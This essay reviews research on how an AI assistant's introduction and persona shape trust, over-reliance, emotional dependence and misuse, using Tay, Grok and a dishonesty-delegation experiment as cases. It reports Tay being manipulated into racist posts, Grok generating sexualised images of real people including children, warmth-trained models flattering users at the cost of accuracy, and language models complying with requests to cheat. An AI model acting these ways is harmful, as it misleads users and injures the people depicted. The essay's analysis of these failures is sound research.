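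Results also differed by country. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the human-like chatbot and were more likely to see it as a friend. Japanese participants reported less trust, and less interest in using it again, when it had the human-like name, picture and writing style without the extra warmth. These findings are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version. The researchers also compared three human-like versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. That makes 108 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance.

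Reani and colleagues found that people who thought the financial adviser was more human-like also trusted it more, which may explain why the argument seems so convincing. The correlation was 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust based on warmth and goodwill, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But when the researchers made the adviser more human-like, neither kind of trust changed detectably. Someone who enjoys a conversation may rate the chatbot highly on everything, which would produce the correlation even if human-likeness had no effect on trust. The survey of metaphors by Cheng and colleagues has the same weakness.

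However, the experiment does not rule out a small effect. The most human-like adviser scored only 0.57 points higher for human-likeness than the most machine-like one. Even if the correlation between human-likeness and trust were entirely causal, that difference would raise trust in the adviser's competence by only about 0.12 points on a 7-point scale. With roughly 157 people using each version, the researchers could easily have missed an effect that small.

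Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, made larger changes to a chatbot's behaviour. They instructed it to show low, medium or high warmth and low, medium or high competence, and 58 people talked to all nine combinations.

| Change in rating out of 7, from low to high | Seems human-like | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| More warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
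| More competence | No detectable effect | +2.3 |

The qualities that make a chatbot seem human are thus largely different from those that make people trust it. Warmth increased trust somewhat, but nearly all of the increase came between low and medium warmth, so people may have been reacting to coldness more than to friendliness. They also encountered every version in turn, which makes differences easier to notice than they would be for someone who uses a single assistant.

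In another part of the study, 57 people talked to chatbots with different levels of empathy. They trusted a chatbot more when it showed that it understood their feelings. Claiming to share those feelings made a chatbot seem more human but didn't raise trust.

What people are told about a chatbot's motives may affect their trust more than its name or face does. In a 2023 experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people that a mental health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. The chatbot's behaviour did not depend on what they were told. People who perceived it as caring also found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Part of this association could arise because people who found the chatbot helpful were more willing to believe that it cared.

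This result is compatible with the tool video's advantage, because companion framing may increase trust in an assistant's goodwill without increasing trust in its facts. A promise of care is a claim about what Lee and See call purpose, and good intentions are much of what a person hopes for in a conversation about their mental health. Chen and colleagues asked about the output of language models in general, for which accuracy matters more. To test this explanation, researchers would need to measure both kinds of trust after the same companion introduction.

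### Accepting wrong answers

In their follow-up with 604 people who rarely used chatbots, Chen and colleagues measured reliance as well as belief. Some participants first watched a video. All of them then answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether everyone is born with fingerprints. An invented assistant called Theta also answered each question. Half of its answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves partway through.

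The videos made almost no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. People matched its answer 77% of the time after the companion video, 76% with no video, 75% after the machine video and 74% after the tool video. The tool video had produced the most trust in the earlier experiment, but it did not lead to more reliance in this one.

The machine video did make people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. Its viewers agreed with 57% of them, compared with about 64% in the other three groups. This caution should not have made them more accurate, because the researchers had made self-contradictory answers right as often as consistent ones. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is more likely to mean that something is wrong, so the same caution could be useful.

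Over-reliance was high regardless of what people had watched. Participants agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, perhaps because many questions had surprising answers. But nobody answered the questions alone before seeing Theta's replies, so some participants may have made the same mistakes without it.

A further analysis suggests how a companion introduction could still have a small effect. People who rated language models higher on reasoning and knowledge agreed with Theta more often, with each extra point on this cognitive scale associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement. Beliefs about emotional capacities made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, the companion video had raised cognitive ratings by roughly half a point. If the relationship is causal, a rise of that size would increase agreement by one to two percentage points, far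 too little for the study to detect.

Warmth during the conversation may have a stronger effect. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. The chatbot wrote neutrally to some participants and gave others the same answers with praise, emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could look things up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

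The warm chatbot about doubled people's odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, a difference that chance alone would produce about three times in 100. It also nearly doubled their odds of agreeing with a right answer, although that result was slightly less certain. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree in general, without making them worse at spotting errors. It did not detectably reduce their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

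Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Those who already trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere. If checking is mostly a personal habit, a friendly or stern introduction can do little to change it.

The same three researchers got a different result when the question had no right answer. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people read about an invented city's flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. Adding praise and emojis made the assistant less persuasive, and people's confidence in the experts fell by about seven points less on average, out of 100. This effect disappeared when the assistant also tailored its explanations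 to each person's work or hobbies.

Neither change detectably affected decisions. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget changed their minds, whatever the assistant's style. People who trusted its competence were more likely to side with it, while emotional trust made no detectable difference. That matches Chen and colleagues' finding that reliance was related to beliefs about AI's ability to think, not its ability to feel. But people rated their trust after deciding, and may have reported more trust in the assistant because they had just sided with it.

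A warmer assistant could also cause more mistakes without changing anyone's trust. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which training language models to sound warmer made them less accurate and more likely to agree with users. Suppose someone accepts three-quarters of Marlow's wrong answers, no matter how friendly it sounds. If a friendlier version gives 16 wrong answers in 100 instead of 12, that person will accept 12 wrong answers instead of nine.

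### Emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means needing an assistant for comfort or company and feeling distress when it is unavailable. A person can check every fact Marlow gives them and still find it hard to get through an evening without talking to it. Tests with right and wrong answers cannot detect this dependence, so the weak results for factual reliance don't rule it out.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service that openly offers companionship. Of 1,182 people who completed a first survey, 439 answered again about a year later. Those who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, which the researchers link to spending less time with other people. The researchers adjusted for dropouts but did not assign anyone to use the service, so people whose friendships were already fading may have turned to Character.AI for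 that reason.

Random assignment deals with this problem. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks, and proposes that anthropomorphism helps explain Replika's social effects. In the largest trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created the versions by adding a pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracting it, which controls a model's manner more reliably than written instructions do.

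| Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones | Difference on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Self-reported reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |

The relationship-seeking versions became less appealing over time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first conversation, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of conversations grew, and it grew faster among people using the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less. They found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

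These differences would probably be smaller between two ordinary products, because the comparison included deliberately cold versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already a little over a quarter of the way from their neutral setting to the most relationship-seeking one. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than the most relationship-seeking ones.

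The five versions differed only in how the AI talked, but by the end people saw the relationship-seeking ones as relatively more like a friend than a tool. The way an assistant talks could therefore weaken the effect of introducing it as a tool.

Ordinary ChatGPT may have some of the same effects. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice. Those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it, although this correlation doesn't show that trust caused the dependence. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), apparently describing the same trial, reports that a month of five-minute daily conversations changed whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we can't tell how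 much their preferences would have changed without it.

A companion introduction could also affect users by changing what they talk about. A line such as "Marlow wants to hear about the interview" invites them to confide. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned to emotional conversations reported 8.6 points more reliance than those assigned to political ones, about three times the effect of the AI's manner. But in Fang's trial, personal conversations tended to produce slightly less emotional dependence than conversations on topics the users chose. The trials compared different topics and measured different things, so they don't show whether an invitation to confide would make users more dependent.

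## Does a playful introduction lead people to trust too much or too little?

A playful introduction may invite people to joke with an assistant, much as a companion introduction may invite them to confide in it. Joking might lead them to trust it too much, because they feel at ease, stop watching for mistakes and accept more wrong answers. They may also take a good joke as a sign of intelligence. Alternatively, they might trust it too little because they decide it is a toy. They might then reject its right answers on serious matters, or never ask about such matters, and stop using it once they tire of the jokes.

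Suppose two people read that Marlow "failed charm school" and later need to know how much interest they will pay on a loan. One, still amused, copies Marlow's figure into a budget without checking it. The other does not think to ask Marlow. A study that measured only average reliance could miss both effects because they would partly cancel out.

A company may write a playful announcement, as xAI did for Grok, or give the assistant a playful personality. Users may also start playing on their own, for instance by asking a new assistant to sing. Most of the evidence concerns personality and users' own play, and much of it comes from voice assistants that companies advertised as tools.

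### Jokes as a way in

For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 people between November 2014 and February 2015 about the voice assistants they used. All said they had used one regularly for at least a month. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now (mostly as a voice-activated search engine) and one used Microsoft's Cortana, including two people who used both Siri and Google Now.

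Thirteen of the 14 people had begun by playing, looking for "Easter eggs", comic replies that the designers had hidden behind particular phrases. Dan, a consultant, said he started this way because he did not know what he could ask. He used Google Now, which had much less personality than Siri, so people evidently can begin by playing without a playful launch or even a very playful assistant.

Luger and Sellen argue that the jokes suggested "social smarts" that the assistants did not have. A person has to understand an odd question to answer it with a well-timed joke, but Siri only had to recognise a phrase that someone had already written a reply to. Denise, an account manager, was surprised that Siri handled the jokes so well when it could not make out her other requests, and wondered whether she had been speaking clearly enough. Sarah, a magazine editor who had largely given up on Siri,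 still swore that it had once answered her sarcasm with sarcasm.

People who considered themselves less technical tended to start with higher expectations and were more likely to blame themselves when something went wrong. Rob, a data analyst, knew that speech recognition was difficult, so failures did not really annoy him. This fits the first prediction, at least for users with little technical knowledge. But high expectations are not the same as over-reliance, and the interviews don't show how often anyone acted on a wrong answer.

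The high expectations did not last. Most people made up their minds about an assistant after it had failed two to six times at an important task. Sarah gave Siri the benefit of the doubt and then concluded, "you're always going to be rubbish." Allan, a doctoral student, stopped asking Siri to book cinema tickets after several attempts. People kept using their assistants for reminders, alarms and the weather, but most would not let them place a phone call or send a long email. Even the two most committed users checked the screen before sending a message.

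Much of this retreat may have been good judgement, even though it looks like the under-reliance in the second prediction. Someone who lets Siri set a timer but not phone the boss has the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommend. The retreat is under-reliance only if the assistant can do the jobs that people no longer give it. Under-reliance may have developed later, as the software improved, because the less technical users tended to assume that an assistant could not learn and tried fewer new things after a failure.

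Thinking of an assistant as a toy also did not make people abandon it. Eleven of the 14 people interviewed considered theirs an entertaining or gimmicky extra, yet most of the group used one every day. Mike, a researcher, at first thought of Siri as a toy for "stupid stuff", then found that it could put appointments in his calendar and kept using it for that. Luger and Sellen report that playful beginnings led to longer-term use in most cases. However, they recruited only people who called themselves regular users, so they did not interview anyone who had laughed at a few jokes and then given up.

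We also cannot tell from the interviews what effect the jokes had, because almost everyone had started with them. The one exception was Andy, who advised people on remote care and wanted to find uses for Siri with his clients. He forgave more of its errors than most, but he had also bought his iPhone especially for Siri, which could by itself explain his patience.

A comparison between products is a little more informative. Luger and Sellen say that Google Now's users had more accurate expectations and described it as a tool, never as "he" or "she". We would expect this if Siri's jokes had inflated expectations. But only five participants used Google Now, and one of them, Emily, said her expectations had always been high and the product still had not met them. The difference could also exist because voice search is easier to understand than a general assistant, with or without jokes.

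### People who rarely used Siri

In *What can I help you with?*, Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues (2017) studied infrequent users, who were missing from those interviews. They recruited 20 Siri users from a university community, most of whom used it less than once a month or had stopped. Each person tried six tasks with Siri, such as sending a text and finding a recipe, and joined a focus group the next day.

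Several participants called Siri "sassy" or said that a personality made it more pleasant to use. Others realized that the personality was scripted, including one who described a "hard-coded personality" that appeared only in response to set questions, which is how Easter eggs work. Another had switched Siri to Japanese and found that it joked less and seemed more like an assistant than a character.

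Some of these people did not trust Siri even to set an alarm. One said they would probably check that it had done so, which defeated the purpose of asking. They complained that Siri misheard accents, made them touch the screen when their hands were full, worked badly with other companies' apps and embarrassed them in public, but they did not blame its jokes. Many also worried about what Apple did with their recordings, and one disliked the thought that Apple might store and sell things they had jokingly said to Siri.

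Cowan and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of iPhone owners had tried Siri but only 30% used it regularly. The second prediction would explain this gap, but so would any of these complaints. The researchers suggest that an assistant that seems human may create unrealistic expectations, but they rely partly on Luger and Sellen for this, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

In 2017, Amanda Purington and colleagues analysed customer reviews of the Echo, Amazon's Alexa speaker. More than half of the reviewers used the name Alexa, although most called the device "it". Reviewers who wrote about the device more as a person tended to be more satisfied, even after the researchers allowed for technical problems. However, happy customers may write more affectionately, and a good review does not show whether someone relies on Alexa for anything important.

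### Experiments with funny and casual chatbots

No published experiment appears to have introduced the same chatbot with either a playful or a plain announcement and then measured how much people relied on it. The closest experiments change how the chatbot talks. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) had 172 people ask a German-speaking chatbot for film recommendations. The chatbot always used GPT-4o, but it was told to be serious, told to joke in one of three styles, or given no instructions about personality. The three styles were affiliative (friendly joking), aggressive (joking at other people's expense) and self-defeating (joking at its own expense).

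| Chatbot's style | Perceived sense of humour (average rating) | User satisfaction (average rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive humour | 3.34 | 2.77 |
| Affiliative humour | 3.25 | 3.51 |
| Serious | 2.65 | 3.69 |
| No set personality | 2.48 | 3.68 |

People noticed the humour, but none of the humorous versions was reliably more satisfying than the version with no set personality, and the aggressive one was clearly less satisfying. Enjoyment of the conversation did not differ reliably between versions. Only 31 to 39 people used each version, so the researchers could have missed a modest positive or negative effect of friendly joking.

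This experiment provides little evidence about either prediction, because Dregger and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted the recommendations or watched the films. The "trust" scale in their questionnaire measures impressions of the chatbot's character, such as whether it seems to mean well. They also excluded 45 people who had exchanged too few messages or finished too quickly. This is a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it could also remove people who gave up on a chatbot because they found it silly.

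The best evidence that humour can change behaviour comes from *Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?* (Sun, Teljeur and colleagues, 2024), a ten-day randomised trial of a chatbot that encouraged physical activity. Friendly humour had a positive effect on activity over time, apparently through people's engagement with the chatbot rather than their motivation to exercise. This counts against the idea that people ignore advice from a funny assistant. Still, most people already believe that they should exercise more, so humour that helps them become more active might not persuade them to accept a wrong answer about a loan.

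Experiments on praise and a casual tone measured trust more directly, with mixed results. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, a 2025 experiment on flattering chatbots, people had a stronger sense of social presence, roughly the feeling that somebody was there, when the chatbot complimented them. Those who felt this more strongly also reported more emotional trust and more trust in the chatbot's competence. The researchers controlled the compliments but not the feeling of presence, so the link between presence and trust is a correlation. When Yazan and colleagues added praise and emojis to the assistant that argued about flood barriers, they detected no change in either kind of trust. They suggest that the plain version may already have seemed warm enough, since people rated its warmth above the middle of the scale.

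The most relevant evidence on reliance is still the fact-checking experiment in which a cheerful style roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. That fits the first prediction, although the chatbot was enthusiastic rather than funny. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven mentioned its manner. Three said it had made them trust the answers more. The other four saw it as a negative, including one who said the chatbot was often wrong despite its "very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor." Seven comments are too few to show which reaction is more common, but they show that people can react to the same style in opposite ways.

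Casual language can reduce reliance too. In their paper on the flood barriers, Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on language models that used their own sociolect, the way their social group speaks. They also cite evidence that emoticons make a writer seem less competent in formal settings. An emoji that suits a film recommendation may therefore make an assistant seem less competent when it explains a public budget.

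People may want to set the tone themselves. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders to adjust eight aspects of a chatbot's personality, including how vibrant and how decent it was. Participants used the chatbot to talk through a stressful deadline, a nightmare about a giant sandwich and a difficult team project. They reported greater trust in it, but this could have been because they had control, rather than because of any particular personality.

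ChatGPT has offered a choice of personalities since the release of GPT-5, which will make playful assistants harder to study outside the laboratory. Someone who picks a joking personality may already trust ChatGPT enough to enjoy being teased by it. If that person then accepts more wrong answers than other users do, the reason may be this existing trust rather than the jokes.

### Which prediction fits better?

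For voice assistants, the interviews suggest that both predictions are partly right, but at different times. People who knew little about the technology expected too much after a playful introduction, and stopped giving the assistant difficult tasks after it failed at a few. They probably stopped more because of the failures than because of the jokes. The interviews offer less support for the idea that people abandon an assistant because it seems like a toy, since many of these people kept using one every day for small tasks.

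Chatbot users may not go through the second stage. Siri's failures were obvious because it phoned the wrong person or fell back on a web search. A chatbot's errors are easier to overlook, so a user whom the jokes have made too trusting may have no reason to become more careful. A chatbot's wit is also more convincing than Siri's was, because the same model writes both the jokes and the answers. A good joke is therefore evidence of the model's skill with language, though not of its accuracy about loans.

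Too much trust therefore seems the greater danger when a chatbot has a playful personality, its user has little technical knowledge and its errors are hard to see. This is partly an inference from how the two kinds of system fail, and the only direct evidence from chatbots is the experiment with a cheerful one. People are more likely to trust an assistant too little on tasks where they have already seen one fail, or in formal settings where jokes seem out of place. For film recommendations and encouragement to exercise, trusting too much or too little usually does little harm.

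A playful announcement could have a different effect from a playful personality, because people read it before they see the assistant do anything. If a joking launch post makes an assistant sound as inept as the "toddler" travel bot that Khadpe and colleagues described, it may put off people who would have found the assistant useful. Grok's announcement combined jokes with benchmark scores, so it may not have had that effect.

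## Can an introduction invite harmful use?

A joking launch post that puts some people off may attract others who want to see how far the assistant will take the joke. Any harm these users cause is deliberate and doesn't have to involve misplaced trust.

One hypothesis is that users learn from an introduction what a system is for and guess what its makers will tolerate. Someone who reads that Marlow "failed charm school" may decide that insulting it is part of the fun, or that it will write an insult about a classmate. The introduction could change what ordinary users are willing to ask, or who uses the system.

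Three other causes could produce the same harm. The safeguards may be weak, so that Marlow carries out requests that other assistants refuse. Millions of people may have access, so that even a rare kind of request is made many times. And some users already have harmful aims when they arrive. A company that likes an edgy image may also spend less on safeguards, which alone could make edgy branding and abuse occur together.

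To separate the introduction's effect from these causes, we have to ask what would have happened with a sober introduction and the same safeguards. In an invented example, 20 of Marlow's users are determined to cause harm and make ten harmful requests each, whichever introduction they see. Another 200 are curious. Half of them make one harmful request after an edgy introduction, but only a tenth do so after a sober one. The sober introduction cuts the number of harmful requests from 300 to 220, while a filter that stops nine in ten would let through only 30 of the 300. The introduction would matter much more if curious people made most of the requests.

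### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot with the personality of an American woman aged 18 to 24. In launch text quoted by the blog Ftrain, Microsoft mentioned research on "conversational understanding" but also promised "casual and playful conversation". It told users that Tay would get smarter the more they chatted with it. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that the company also suggested asking Tay for jokes and horoscopes, or sending it selfies for "fun but honest comments".

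Users soon asked Tay about race and politics, and it posted praise of Hitler and abuse of the game designer Zoe Quinn. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said the company was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). He attributed the posts to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in Tay. Journalists traced part of the attack to the message boards 4chan and 8chan, where people shared ways to make Tay repeat racist statements. Critics replied that Microsoft had put an easily abused bot on a platform known for harassment. A weak safeguard, open access and users who had come to make trouble were therefore all present as rival causes.

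Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, to learn what people thought it was. They found two main reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a naive program that the worst of humanity had corrupted. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to the murderous machines of science fiction. Microsoft had meant Tay to be a fun tool for young people, so the launch text had evidently not settled how users saw it. But many of the tweets were about Tay's collapse, and they do not show what the attackers had read or why they joined in.

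Tay used the technology behind XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that had 20 million registered users in China in 2016. XiaoIce was also playful. It told jokes and ghost stories, had opinions and could be capricious, but Neff and Nagy report that it was by all accounts better behaved than Tay. A playful character alone is therefore not enough to cause a disaster like Tay's. We cannot tell from this comparison what did cause it, because the two bots had different users and XiaoIce ran on less public networks.

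The organised users would probably have targeted Tay even if Microsoft had introduced it soberly, provided it had the same vulnerability. Making a large company's chatbot praise Hitler is a prank whether or not the company has advertised the bot as fun. An honest, sober introduction would also have told these users that Tay learned from its conversations, which was the most useful fact for them.

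The argument for a different introduction is stronger when it comes to casual users. *Tay*, a post on a site of the Harvard Digital Data Design Institute, raises the possibility that a different persona and a shared purpose of advancing AI would have drawn a smaller and less destructive crowd. That is a guess, and part of the benefit would come from fewer people using the bot at all.

People were also rude to chatbots long before Tay. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study by De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry, who found that people tended to dominate chatbots, insult them and assume they were stupid. They also cite research from 2015 in which people regularly used swear words and sexual language with a chatbot. These findings suggest that some abuse happens even without an edgy launch, but they do not show how much a different description would have prevented.

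Presentation may affect people's reactions more when the bot is the rude one. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby presented his chatbot Parry as a paranoid person, and it made crude and often abusive comments. Users expected this and took the outbursts as part of the character. Similarly, people may be slower to report an offensive answer from an assistant advertised as having a "rebellious streak", because they think it is working as intended.

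### Grok

xAI's 2023 promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions" was an unusually direct statement about what the company would tolerate. Journalists passed it on. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Launches X’s AI Tool Grok, a ‘Rebellious’ Rival to ChatGPT* had both "rebellious" and "spicy" in its full headline.

The day after the announcement, Musk posted an example in which Grok gave four joking steps for making cocaine. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot*, Grok added that it was "just kidding" and that nobody should try it. The answer was useless to a criminal, but users saw the head of the company treating a request for something illegal as entertainment. xAI had also written, much less prominently, that it wanted to empower users "subject to the law" and would work on safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

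xAI launched an image tool, Grok Imagine, in July 2025. In late December, people on Musk's social network X began asking Grok in large numbers to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to figures from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

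Regulators have focused on the safeguards. In June, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) announced in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper protections. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the companies did not finish assessing the tool's effects on privacy until March 2026, eight months after the launch. They have promised the commissioner quarterly reports and independent audits, but the commissioner cannot fine them or order changes.

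The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, it noted that X said it had stopped people from using the Grok account to create intimate images. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, described findings that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its legal duties.

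The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would investigate whether X had properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks. The case was still open in early December. Vergnolle, who has studied the case, found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

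In the Canadian announcement, the privacy commissioner blames missing safeguards and does not mention Grok's branding. That omission is weak evidence against the signalling hypothesis, since the commissioner was enforcing a privacy law and had no reason to study slogans. Vergnolle does connect branding to safeguards, arguing that xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value." If she is right, the pursuit of edginess led to harm through xAI's engineering decisions, and might have done so even if users had never heard the word "spicy". But she was writing an opinion article, and xAI's motives are hard to establish from outside.

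The timing suggests that the 2023 announcement was not the main cause. xAI had introduced Grok as "rebellious" two years before the flood of images began, and the image tool had been available for about five months. Grok posted its pictures publicly, so by then people on X could see that such requests worked and did not need a slogan to know what xAI would tolerate. With a sober introduction and the same safeguards, the flood would probably still have come, though perhaps more slowly if fewer people had thought to try the first requests.

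The influence of labels inside the product is harder to dismiss, because users may never read a launch post but they see a setting's name just before choosing what to make. Vergnolle links to a press release about one example, a "spicy mode" for Grok's video generator. Removing only the name of such a setting would be a different change from removing the function itself.

### Cheating through a machine

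Neither scandal had a comparison group, but the experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) did. It tested how people give a machine instructions, not how a company introduces it. The researchers asked 597 people to roll a die ten times in private. People earned one US cent for each reported one, two cents for each reported two and so on, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest left the reporting to a program. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four reporting methods.

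| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what the program should report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make people feel less bad about cheating. Someone who writes rules must spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a two, while someone with a dial can turn it towards profit without saying how the program should get there. The results were almost the same in a second experiment with 801 people, in which those offered a program could choose whether to use it.

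The fall to 15% may exaggerate the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been classed as honest about 14% of the time. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

This experiment is still the closest causal evidence on whether presentation can invite harm. The researchers kept the temptation the same but changed what people saw when they gave their instructions, then counted deliberate wrongdoing. No program refused to cheat, so differences in safeguards cannot explain the results.

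But participants read no launch claims and were not introduced to an assistant with a personality, and the exact wording of the dial's labels seemed to matter little. When Köbis and colleagues relabelled its ends "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", the results hardly changed. Whether people had to state the dishonest act apparently mattered more. A "spicy" setting might have a similar effect, because it lets a user choose a mood and leave the details to the software, but nobody in these experiments used one.

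The effect was much smaller when people typed instructions, as most chatbot users do. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model. Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people wrote rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked the language model to cheat more often than the human.

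About half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, even though obeying would have earned them more. The language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, but the result shows that the harm from the same requests can depend heavily on safeguards.

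A sober introduction might not discourage cheating either, if it reminds people that they are dealing with a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they interacted with a machine instead of a person, and dishonest people preferred the machine. Cohn's participants cheated while interacting with a machine, whereas Köbis's used a machine to cheat for them. That may be why only Cohn found a difference between machines and people.

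A product can also invite harm without jokes. Köbis and colleagues mention rental software that its makers marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", and which was later involved in unlawful price fixing. This marketing framed the software as a tool, and it gave landlords a clearer idea of what they could use it for than Grok's jokes gave Grok's users.

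## How long do first impressions last?

In an invented example, two people start using Marlow. One has read that it gets 90% of answers right and the other has heard 60%, while the true figure is 75%. Each gives the introduction as much weight as 20 answers they have checked themselves, so the first person starts as if they had seen 18 right answers out of 20, and the second as if they had seen 12. After 20 real answers, 15 of them right, the first person's estimate is 33 out of 40, or 82.5%.

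| | Heard 90% | Heard 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before use | 90% | 60% |
| After 20 answers, noticing every error | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| After 180 answers, noticing every error | 76.5% | 73.5% |
| After 180 answers, noticing half the errors | 87.8% | 84.8% |

If both people notice every error, the gap between their estimates shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15 after 20 answers and to three after 180, and both end up close to Marlow's true accuracy. If they miss half the errors, the gap shrinks just as fast, but Marlow seems to be right 87.5% of the time and both estimates move towards that figure. The person who started too sceptical reaches the true accuracy after 24 answers and then overestimates it.

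How long a first impression lasts therefore depends on how much feedback people get. The example also shows that which introduction people received can stop making a difference while they are all still wrong about the system.

Most experiments on introductions end too soon to show how long first impressions last. The landing-page study lasted one session, and the drivers in Körber's study made a single trip. Most of the longer studies are on laboratory automation and cruise control.

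### What experience corrects

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, ran an experiment much like the example. People did two tasks at once with help from automation that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some of them that it was 90% reliable, some 75% and some 60%. They ran one version over two days and another over four.

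At the start, people expected the automation to be as reliable as the researchers had told them it was. After the first day, the estimates of those told it was 90% reliable no longer differed detectably from its real reliability. Those told 60% kept underestimating it until the end, even in the four-day version.

Both false figures were 15 points out, so in the simple example the two errors would last equally long. One possible explanation for the difference is that people gave failures more weight than successes. That would lower everyone's estimate, which helps correct one that began too high but slows the correction of one that began too low. If each failure counted one and a half times in the example, after 100 answers the estimate that began too high would be about 70% and the other about 66%.

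The false figures had little effect on how much people used the automation. Use mostly stayed the same or increased with experience in every group. A mistaken belief can apparently last for days without much effect on behaviour, at least in a laboratory.

People can notice whether a particular problem occurs more easily than they can check a percentage, because few people keep a tally. Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested descriptions of particular problems in a simulator study, which Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also covers. The study used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but cannot handle every situation.

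Three groups of 17 drivers read different descriptions of the same system. One description was correct, one was idealised and left out the system's problems, and one warned of extra problems that never occurred. All 51 drivers then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

The other drivers' beliefs about the system moved towards those of the correctly informed group. Trust rose steadily among the correctly informed drivers, even though they experienced the system's real problems. It started lower among drivers who had read about extra problems, but also rose. Among drivers who had read the idealised description, trust fell from one drive to the next and did not recover.

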